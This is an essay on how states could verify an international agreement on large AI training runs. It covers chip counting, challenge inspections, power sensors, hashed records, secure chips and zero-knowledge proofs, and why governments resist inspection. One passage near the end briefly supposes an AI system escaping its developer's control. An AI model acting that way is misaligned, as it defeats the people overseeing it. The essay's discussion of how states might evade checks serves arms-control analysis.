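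These methods will become less effective if AI systems take over more AI development, since fewer people will know what is happening. But a secret project would still need people to build and maintain its data centre.

Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects by intercepting communications, recruiting informants or following payments for chips. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Intelligence is less useful for persuading other countries, because a government may refuse to explain how it obtained the evidence. Arms treaties since the 1970s have allowed states to monitor each other by national technical means and forbidden them to interfere with this monitoring, and an AI agreement could do the same.

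### Demanding an inspection

If a state suspected a breach at a particular site, it could request a challenge inspection at short notice. Counting the chips would often be enough to settle the question, since a warehouse with 20,000 undeclared AI chips is hard to explain. However, inspectors would learn nothing about other buildings, so the inspection's value depends on the information that led them to that site.

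The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand challenge inspections anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. No government has used this power. Scher suggests that inspectors looking for secret AI research might need a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had agreed to appoint. Requiring a warrant could discourage frivolous requests, but the judge would have to decide quickly, because an operator could stop a prohibited job long before inspectors arrived. Stored fingerprints of earlier records and independent power readings would help inspectors reconstruct what had happened.

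### Weighing the evidence

The joint secretariat would compare what a state declared, what inspectors found and what others reported. The IAEA uses the same three kinds of information to assess nuclear programmes. Suppose an operator declares 50,000 H100s at a site, but sales records show that 60,000 arrived. The operator says the other 10,000 are spares. If inspectors find them in boxes and power readings match 50,000 working chips, they can close the case. If the site is using 14 megawatts more than 50,000 chips would need, they have reason to keep investigating.

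Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. The secretariat could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, require closer monitoring there, or ask the operator to pause a cluster. Penalties would come later, and the parties might want a separate political body to decide on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical body for verification and an executive council that would begin with the United States and China. A two-member council could easily deadlock if one member were the suspect, so the technical body should at least be able to report its findings without the council's approval.

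Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Each would ideally address every way of cheating on its own.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which programs and data the chips used | A skilled state may defeat them | Limited versions exist |
| Network taps | What data passed between chips or servers | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development |
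| Power and other sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Large margin of error | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Breaches that staff know about | Somebody has to come forward | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Breaches that staff try to hide | People may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Projects hidden from inspectors | Others may not trust the evidence | Already in use |

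Several weak checks can be strong together. If each of the six misses half of all breaches, and they fail independently, only about 1.6% of breaches (0.5⁶) will escape them all. Real checks are not independent. A small, loyal team could defeat the whistleblower programme and the interviews for the same reason. A hidden data centre would have no taps or sensors installed. If chip tracking and built-in controls also fail to cover it, only the three methods that depend on people and intelligence remain, and together they would miss 12.5% of breaches under the same assumptions.

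Even a small chance that all the checks fail together can account for most missed breaches. Suppose each of the six checks misses half of breaches overall, and there is a 10% chance that a state has found a way to evade all six at once. If the checks otherwise fail independently, all six would miss about 10.7% of breaches, almost seven times as many as if they always failed independently. The checks can also strengthen each other. For example, a state would need engineers to tamper with thousands of chips, and one of them might reveal it.

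More checks produce more false alarms too. If each of six independent checks wrongly reported a breach in 5% of years, a state that kept its promises would face at least one false alarm in about 26% of years. If the secretariat waited for two checks to agree before taking serious action, false alarms would fall to about 3% of years, but the share of missed breaches would rise from 1.6% to 11%. This is a good reason to start a conversation after a single warning and require more evidence before doing anything harsher.

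### Finding out in time

The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze said that verification should make it possible to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" (quoted in Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification*, 2021). For a secret training run, that means detecting it before the run ends. If operators report every three months and the secretariat needs another month to study the records, ask questions and arrange a visit, it might not confirm a 100-day run until day 120. With monthly reports, it could do so by day 60.

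A state with more chips could finish a run sooner. A million H100s would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, before the secretariat had studied the first monthly report. Inspectors would therefore need automatic daily readings from the countries with the most chips.

The odds of detecting a breach depend on how long inspectors have to find it. If a check has a 50% chance of catching a breach over a year, and the chance is the same every day, it has only a 17% chance of catching it within 100 days. Even six fully independent checks of this kind would fail to catch about 32% of 100-day training runs before they finished. A compulsory pause between training and first use would give inspectors more time to examine declared runs, but a state that had concealed a run would presumably ignore the pause too.

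### What inspectors could use now

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In Daley's agreement, visits and interviews would provide oversight, and repeating a sample of the recorded work would provide proof. Sensors and secure chips would be part of the infrastructure.

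Oversight is the most advanced of these approaches. States could quickly start counting chips, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, and they already have satellites and intelligence agencies. Some chip tracking could follow soon. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks on exported chips that the United States could introduce in about a year.

Reliable proof and infrastructure will take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. They expected most other technical methods to need years of research. In 2026, Shih and colleagues were still calling for more research and testing to find arrangements both countries could accept.

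AI Frontiers argues that inspectors with enough access could enforce even detailed limits on AI development using today's methods, so governments need not wait for new ones. Harack and colleagues are less optimistic, largely because they assume that inspectors will get less access. They expect intelligence agencies and armed forces to use AI for secret work that an agreement may also have to cover. They therefore want special monitoring hardware in data centres, and a jointly checked data centre that can analyse the results without revealing secrets. AI Frontiers assumes that frightened governments would accept open inspection of their companies. Even if they did, whole-lab inspection would cover only known laboratories, and inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips.

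States could begin with a partial system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons for AI, recommends setting one up early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly if governments later want stronger checks. Daley's agreement could sensibly start with chip inventories, monthly reports and a few practice inspections at commercial data centres. States would then have working procedures before they needed them in a crisis.

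### Why a compute threshold ages

A threshold becomes less useful as developers find better algorithms. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years. About 10,700 H100s using 15 megawatts could do that in 100 days, and a cluster of that size is close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. A year later, the same job would need about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts, and better chips would shrink the cluster further.

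Lowering the threshold would keep the same abilities under control but would cover many more data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, so they propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²². They would also require any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Enforcing these rules would be a much larger undertaking than giving notice of a few very large runs. Even 10²⁴ FLOP is not far below what some impressive models have needed, since DeepSeek's R1 took only about four times as much.

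A rule that counted only the main training run would also miss later computation. Developers can improve a trained model's results by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers, or by letting it reason for longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. This limit is difficult to check because the model spends much of this training generating answers, which can look like ordinary customer use. Longer reasoning is even harder to regulate because it uses the same chips in the same way as a commercial service.

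Inspectors would have little chance of finding research into better algorithms, because much of it needs little computing power. Scher cites an analysis of the methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of those methods using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need bigger tests, but it could make considerable progress first.

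For these reasons, Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to permanently prevent any particular ability from spreading, but they think it could show governments what the newest systems can do in time to prepare defences. Verification therefore suits an agreement about advance warning better than a permanent ban. The parties could review the threshold every year and adjust it to keep covering the most advanced projects. They could also test each other's released models. If a model was far more capable than its declared training would explain, its developer might have found a better method or hidden part of the work, and inspectors would have reason to find out which.

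## Why would a state refuse inspection?

A state may refuse inspection even when it is keeping an agreement, because inspectors who can confirm this may also learn how to attack it or compete with it. This problem, known as the transparency–security trade-off, is likely to be severe for AI, since one data centre can serve companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies. A state may also want to keep a lead, object to foreign officials on its territory, or expect the other side to cheat. Several of these objections are strong against letting inspectors roam through AI laboratories but much weaker against a narrow check on large training runs.

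### Too little openness or too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model to explain why states so often refuse inspection. The paper argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, is only part of the reason, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

In the model, one state might secretly arm and a second wants to prevent it. In each round, the second state either acts against the first, for instance by attacking it or building weapons of its own, or offers it a share of what they are disputing. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm. Greater openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also improve the inspecting state's chances in a war by exposing the inspected state's weaknesses.

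An agreement saves both states the cost of an arms race or a war. The inspecting state can use some of its saving to reward the other for complying, and can withdraw the reward if it discovers cheating. Suppose the reward is worth 10. Between one inspection and the next, a secret programme costs 0.7 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon that would leave its owner 80 better off than having no agreement. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 80 − 0.7, or 7.3. The cheating state loses the reward if the weapon works, because everyone then learns of it, or if inspectors catch the unfinished programme, which they do with probability *t*. The expected loss is therefore 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*), which exceeds the expected gain when *t* is above 0.7.

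Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, openness must be at least 0.7 to deter cheating. Suppose also that above 0.5, inspectors would learn so much that their government would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. No level of openness would then work, because the inspected state would cheat at any level below 0.7 and the inspecting state would attack at any level above 0.5. If openness were safe up to 0.8, any level between 0.7 and 0.8 would work.

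Coe and Vaynman also find, surprisingly, that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Suppose the secret weapon would bring a gain of 160 instead of 80. The expected gain from cheating is then 15.3, which is more than the whole reward, so even perfect inspections at the same intervals would not deter it. But inspecting twice as often halves both the cost of the programme and its chance of success between visits. The expected gain falls to 7.65, and catching about 75% of unfinished programmes at each visit is enough to deter cheating.

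This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that a state can make only modest progress before the other side has a chance to notice, but AI that designs better AI might advance a long way between inspections. The second is that arming is purely a cost. Training a large AI model can make money, so a state that agreed to stop would give up income as well as military power. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that they leave out agreements that restrict valuable civilian activity. Daley's proposed agreement avoids much of this problem because it requires notice of large training runs without limiting them.

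In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that, in their model, a state that has no agreement with its rival stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, even when the rival already knows it is arming. Refusal is therefore weak evidence of a hidden programme, which is partly why American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before the 2003 war. An enforced regime could make the same mistake if it treats refusal as a breach. Presuming guilt is fairer when a state refuses a specific visit that it had previously accepted as safe.

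The appendix extends the model to two states, each of which can arm itself and inspect the other. An agreement is possible if the trade-off is mild enough for both, but a severe trade-off for either one can prevent it. A state has more to lose if the inspected sites belong to its armed forces or if its government keeps most of its affairs secret. An American inspection of a Chinese military data centre would therefore probably be harder to arrange than an inspection of a commercial data centre in either country.

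The historical evidence comes from Iraq, the interwar period and the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman chose cases in which they could examine what officials thought about inspection. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this does not mean the trade-off caused all of that spending, since other disputes also divided the rivals.

### Some technologies are harder to inspect

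The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but a military drone may look the same as a commercial one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more secrets when both sectors use the technology widely.

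Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of these technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few technical obstacles |
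| Hard to distinguish | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Easy to distinguish | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Many agreements, using intelligence or restricted visits |
| Hard to distinguish | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". The only agreement covering this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of inspection. Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone because inspectors who visit a plant that makes reactor fuel learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, even though the plant can also make material for bombs.

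A technology can also move between groups. Satellites entered the dead zone around 1970, as they took on more military and commercial tasks and became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also destroy it.

The pattern is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves. They also excluded technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. Much military AI is of this kind, so their prediction about AI extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. Supporters of an AI agreement, however, think states have a great deal to gain from limiting AI.

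### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any signs that a system has a military purpose may be deep in its code, and an inspector who could read that code might learn about many other weapons and products. They think this problem will remain even after governments better understand what AI can do.

Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for a project to build superintelligence. They expect such a project to need the very largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian work. Superintelligence would not yet be part of the economy, because it would not yet exist. A government could also keep the computers that train it apart from those that run military AI. They argue that the danger would be so great that states would accept the loss of some secrets to prevent it. They concede that control would become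 harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

This argument is stronger about the project's scale than about its separation from the economy. A superintelligence project might have no customers, but it could use the same chips, engineers and methods as a company's commercial models. Inspectors would then see the company's other work unless a government had separated it from the project beforehand.

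Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster is a large physical installation that outsiders can find. But the work inside is more like that of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An agreement to count chips and announce large training runs mostly concerns the installation, while a ban on dangerous military uses would require inspectors to examine the work inside, which puts it much closer to the dead zone.

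### Keeping a lead

A state that expects AI to bring a lasting advantage has a reason to refuse any agreement that would help others catch up. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours international rules because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and rules that slowed everyone would narrow the gap. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips, software and expertise.

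Some supporters of verification accept part of this reasoning. Scher and Thiergart note that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strict controls on chip exports and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead. But Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over the most important inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. A government that expects its advantage to shrink might get better terms by negotiating while it is still ahead.

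The value of a lead also depends on what the leading state must disclose. Giving notice of a training run would not stop it from finishing first, but revealing its training method could remove the lead altogether.

### Theft of models and methods

A state might refuse inspection because inspectors could do serious damage without taking model weights. An expert who sees a successful training method may remember enough to use it in their own country, and searching inspectors as they leave would not prevent this.

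Dodge and Hochberg believe that DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 partly on the answers of Western models, despite rules against doing so. If they are right, a rival can learn a lot just by using a product. Refusing inspection would not prevent this kind of copying, but it could protect unreleased models and failed experiments, which inspectors might see and customers cannot. Knowing which approaches had failed could save a competitor a lot of time and computing power.

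Even a narrow set of records could become revealing. Daley points out that repeated reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its equipment is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, and could store them to analyse years later with better AI. A government deciding which records to release therefore has to guess what a rival could learn from them with future AI.

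Better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach, because a state that fears sophisticated analysis will release less information. Its rival then becomes less certain that the first state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the first state more worried about spying. Daley argues that domestic opponents can reinforce this cycle by treating every remaining doubt as a reason to demand stricter checks.

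### Commercial secrets

Companies may resist inspection, even when their government supports it, because they would worry about losing trade secrets to foreign competitors. A government might share that concern because a strong economy also helps fund its military.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The negotiations failed, partly because of this lobbying and partly because of disagreements about export controls and research into defences against biological weapons. Chemical companies also pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but governments still reached an agreement. Industry can therefore change the terms of an inspection system, but it does not always prevent one.

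AI companies might even see advantages in joining. In their essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that companies could accept shared standards in return for better-paid government work, access to valuable markets and help with compliance costs. But the standards they have in mind would separate military from civilian AI, and a company would probably want much more in return for showing a competitor's government how it trains its best model.

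### Military and intelligence uses

A government may have military secrets in an ordinary commercial data centre. According to Daley, inspectors checking a training run might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. From these they could learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power, where shortages would occur and which sites supported national security. Moving secret work to separate buildings would help, but the move might show a rival how much of it there was.

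A recent discovery in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, shows why a state might not want to share what its AI can do. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly informed the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods.

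A government that knew how to exploit such weaknesses might be able to read a rival's communications until the rival changed its systems. It would also have a defensive reason for secrecy, since publishing the method could expose its own networks. The companies' statement contains no indication that the United States has used the discovery for spying. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and support the government's call to move faster to newer standards that the discovery does not affect.

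How much an inspection would have revealed depends on its scope. Foreign inspectors who could read either company's code and messages might have learned of the weaknesses before anyone had decided what to make public. Inspectors who only checked the number of chips and the size of training runs would have learned nothing about them. The secret will become less valuable as organisations replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones earlier.

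The two companies showed that a developer can announce a dangerous capability without explaining how it works. But rival researchers still learned from the announcement that there is something to find. A state required to disclose its capabilities would face this problem every time its AI made a discovery with military value.

### Fear of becoming a target

Inspection can also help a rival plan an attack. Vaynman and Volpe note that what inspectors learn in civilian factories could help their government choose targets in a war or find opportunities for sabotage in peacetime. Satellites can already locate the largest data centres, but inspectors might also learn which buildings matter most, how power and cooling reach them, and which equipment would take longest to replace.

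In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that sharing information may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. This is especially worrying for AI because data centres are legitimate targets under MAIM, the proposal that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. Mueller suggests that backup facilities and other ways of recovering from damage could make an attack less worthwhile without threatening anyone. However, private companies may not want to pay for such protection.

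Openness can also remove a reason for attack. In the 1960s West German officials worried that nuclear inspections would expose industrial secrets, but they recognised that inspections could show Moscow that their country was not building a bomb. A state could open its AI programme for the same reason, if its rival would find the programme acceptable.

### Sovereignty

Some governments object in principle to foreign officials inspecting their territory. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. For AI, inspectors might also need powers over private companies and their employees, so a government could face legal challenges at home as well as criticism for giving up authority.

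A government that cites sovereignty to refuse inspection may be hiding more practical worries. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may discover a weak economy, corruption or divisions within the armed forces. A secretive government may want to hide these from its own citizens as much as from foreigners. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power, and they became more willing to accept inspections.

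Negotiators could misunderstand a refusal if they took it only as a matter of principle. Restricting inspectors to a few agreed buildings might satisfy a government worried about its security services, but it would do little for one that could not accept foreign inspection anywhere.

### Doubt that the other side will comply

A state also has little reason to accept restrictions if it expects its rival to ignore them. Baker and colleagues point out that one-sided restraint could put a country at a strategic disadvantage. Dodge and Hochberg believe this would happen to the United States, because American courts would enforce an agreement at home while China's Communist Party would let its members break the rules. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements as evidence.

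Good inspections partly answer this objection because they let a state rely on evidence instead of a rival's promises. China's trade record is a reason to insist on them, but it does not show how China would behave if the United States could quickly detect a breach and stop complying in response.

Detecting violations may not be enough, however. Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but did not respond to strongly enough to stop. A state that expects a similarly weak response to violations of an AI agreement could reasonably refuse to join, even if it trusts the inspectors.

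### Can inspectors count and cap AI?

Dodge and Hochberg's broadest objection is that governments cannot count and cap AI as they can a class of weapon. A treaty can limit missiles because a missile is a particular object with a military purpose. The same AI model could write a legal document, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, with no change to an inspector's inventory. In their view, countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and inspectors cannot usefully limit any of these.

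They are right about much of this. A developer can copy a model's weights while leaving the original in place, and no inspector can tell from a model alone how its owner will use it. A treaty that allowed each country a fixed number of "military AIs" would be nearly meaningless.

Chips are easier to inspect than models because they are physical objects. Scher and Thiergart consider three goals that do not require inspectors to decide whether a model is a weapon: locating chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that reported test results are genuine. They use the size of a run as a proxy for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to check it directly. An agreement based on these checks would miss some dangerous uses but could give warning of the largest projects.

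Dodge and Hochberg's policy would also depend on tracking chips. They acknowledge that some chips evade existing export controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review also found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls can slow a rival even if some chips get through, but a verification system could fail if those chips were enough for a secret training run. However, inspectors with a country's consent could enter its data centres, which officials enforcing export controls from abroad usually cannot do.

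Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could instead agree on how they may use technologies in the dead zone. They might, for instance, forbid AI-assisted attacks on each other's power grids and respond to any attack they observed. This would require no access to laboratories, so governments would risk exposing fewer secrets. But a state could respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a limited cyberattack, but it would be too late if an AI system had already escaped its developer's control or disabled another country's nuclear deterrent.

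## Can inspectors confirm compliance without learning secrets?

Inspectors can already confirm simple facts, such as how many chips a building holds, without learning much else. It is harder to confirm what the chips computed, because the evidence includes the model, data and training method that the inspected state wants to protect. Several techniques would give inspectors only a short answer about compliance instead of that evidence. In theory, they could check a narrow claim about a large training run, but nobody knows whether they would work against a government determined to cheat. Success would matter because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, some agreement is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except compliance.

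### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors into a site but limits what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. It may also restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present. If the host closes off an area, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

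In a data centre, inspectors might pick 200 racks at random from a floor plan. Staff would cover anything that identified customers, and the inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared list. Governments could do this now for little more than the cost of the visit.

However, the method protects only secrets that people can see, and a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres away from military sites and other data centres, so that inspectors have fewer unrelated secrets to avoid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters. A mistake that leaked model weights would be hard to undo, because copying them involves none of the physical obstacles that slow the spread of bomb material, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

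### Information barriers

With an information barrier, a machine examines the secret information and shows people only whether it passed the check. Nuclear laboratories developed the idea for verifying warhead dismantlement, because inspectors need to know that the host is not taking apart a dummy. Radiation measurements could confirm this, but would also reveal which isotopes a warhead contains and how much of each. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), states treat these details as military secrets, and many experts think the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing them.

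One solution, which *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes, is to compare each warhead with a template. The two sides first establish that one warhead is genuine, and a detector measures it. The same kind of detector then measures later warheads. A computer in a sealed box compares each new measurement with the first and shows a green light for a match or a red light for a mismatch.

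American researchers built systems that give only this kind of verdict, including CIVET and TRIS, but no treaty has used one to authenticate warheads. The main difficulty is that either side could rig the box. The host could make it show green for a dummy warhead, and the inspectors could make it store the measurements. The neutron-beam design records the measurements with analogue parts instead of digital electronics, so that neither side has to trust a computer.

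A data centre could use a similar comparison. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a "signature check" in which inspectors get temporary access to record the electric current that chips draw during permitted work. Later, sensors outside the chips raise an alarm if the current no longer matches the recording. Earlier experiments tried the simpler task of telling training from other work, and one reached 97% accuracy on families of models it had not seen. That accuracy may still be too low for routine use. If a system wrongly flagged 3% of honest jobs, a data centre that ran 10,000 of them a day would have 300 false alarms daily.

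Accuracy also falls when operators disguise their work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that readings taken inside a chip come from hardware the operator controls. Inspectors could rely on them only with tamper-resistant circuits and monitoring software that do not exist yet.

### Records that the inspected state keeps

The inspected state could also keep all the evidence itself, provided it cannot alter that evidence later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device would send inspectors only hashes, digital fingerprints that do not reveal the traffic's contents.

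Months later, the inspectors can choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator loads the data into a sealed computer room inside its own building. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the recorded work and release only an answer in an agreed form. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how large the data centre is.

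An operator might try to hide the results of secret work in the timing of messages or in spare fields in their headers. The device rewrites those fields and changes the timing, which makes the results hard to get out of the building, though it cannot stop the secret computation itself.

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round numbers, and small differences in setup change the rounding. A cheater could hide information in the resulting differences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a way to reproduce a model's answers exactly, even on different hardware, if the operator records the original setup. The method's inventor demonstrated it on a model with about 4 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model.

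The cable device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. For a complete system, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 290,000 H100s at $30,000 each, 1% would be $87 million.

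### Chips that report their own use

In attestation, a chip signs a certificate of what it has run. Built-in circuits first check that the chip starts with approved software. The certificate contains only hashes of the programs and data, so inspectors can check it without seeing either.

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor that checks each job against agreed rules and blocks any that break them. The processor would not have to send details of the work to a foreign government. An agreed number of states would have to approve any change to the rules, and the chip would disable itself if it detected tampering.

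Companies already sell chips with simpler security features, but the chips a treaty would rely on are still a proposal. One unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is how to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Even if a secure chip has no hidden flaw, the software running around it can create weaknesses, which is why *OVIG* (2026) calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary". A device that can block training also gives whoever controls it power over another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any use of that power.

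### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that, before committing to a partnership, wants evidence that an AI-designed drug has the claimed properties. The prospective partner could prove this without disclosing the molecule's structure.

To use the method in an AI agreement, a developer would first publish a hash of its secret records. Both sides would write the rule as a calculation. The developer would run the calculation on the records and produce a proof, which inspectors would check with a short program. If the records broke the rule, producing a proof that passed would be practically impossible.

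The proofs take a lot of computing power. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports tests in which a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). The original calculation would take that chip well under a second. At the same rate, one A100 would need roughly 500 million years to prove every step of a 10²⁷-FLOP run.

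Random sampling keeps the amount of computation manageable. A hundred A100s could prove 3,200 such calculations, the same number as in the audit of hashed records, in about seven hours.

zkLLM proves facts about using a model, but proving facts about training one is harder. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes early work on proofs of training that handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical method. In June 2026, *OVIG* still described proof systems as too resource-intensive and difficult for routine training of large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method for checking a model's answers, but it can expose some of the model's internal values and does not yet rule out every kind of forgery.

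A rival can still learn something from a "zero knowledge" proof. zkLLM hides a model's weights but requires its basic structure to be public. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for commercial AI services, lists what it leaves visible, including when the company updates its model, an upper limit on the model's size and, in the standard mode, how many tokens the model uses to reason before answering. Most of this would be harmless for a customer to learn, but a foreign intelligence agency might want to know how often a laboratory updates its best model.

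### Showing that a run stayed under a threshold

Suppose a data centre has 400,000 H100s, and its owner says that its largest training run in the past 100 days used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold for declaring a run is 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, so counting them cannot show whether the run stayed below the threshold. Inspectors must rule out that the run secretly used another 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 29% of the site's capacity.

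The inspection could combine several of these techniques:

1. The governments agree in advance on what counts as one run, and on three possible answers: "under", "over" and "not confirmed".
2. The owner divides its log into slices of equal chip time. Each slice states what the chips were doing and how many operations belonged to the run. The owner sends the inspectors a hash of each slice soon after the work is done.
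3. Inspectors count the chips under managed access and confirm that the slices cover all the available chip time.
4. They choose slices at random. Computers in the sealed room repeat part of the work in each one, and power readings help to check slices in which the chips were supposedly idle.
5. The computers add up the operations that belonged to the run and release one of the three answers.

The table shows how many slices inspectors would need to check for a 99% chance of finding a false one, if the test always recognises false records.

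| Size of run claimed | Hidden share of capacity needed to reach the threshold | Slices to check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 29% | 14 |
| 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.2% | 62 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.72% | 635 |

The inspectors would learn the number of chips and the final answer, but the model, data and method would stay in the room. A cryptographic proof could replace the last step, because proving that a list of numbers totals less than a limit is much easier than proving a training run. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) uses proofs for similar threshold checks between pieces of software. The inspectors would still need to test the slices, because a proof can be valid even if the numbers in it are false.

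The governments would also have to limit the questions inspectors could ask. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the range of possible sizes for the training run to about a thousandth of its original width.

### Who builds the equipment?

Each side would suspect equipment built by the other. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts. Even an electron microscope may not reveal the change. Publishing the design helps only if the finished chip matches it. As a precaution, the builder could supply several identical devices and let the other side choose which to install and which to take apart.

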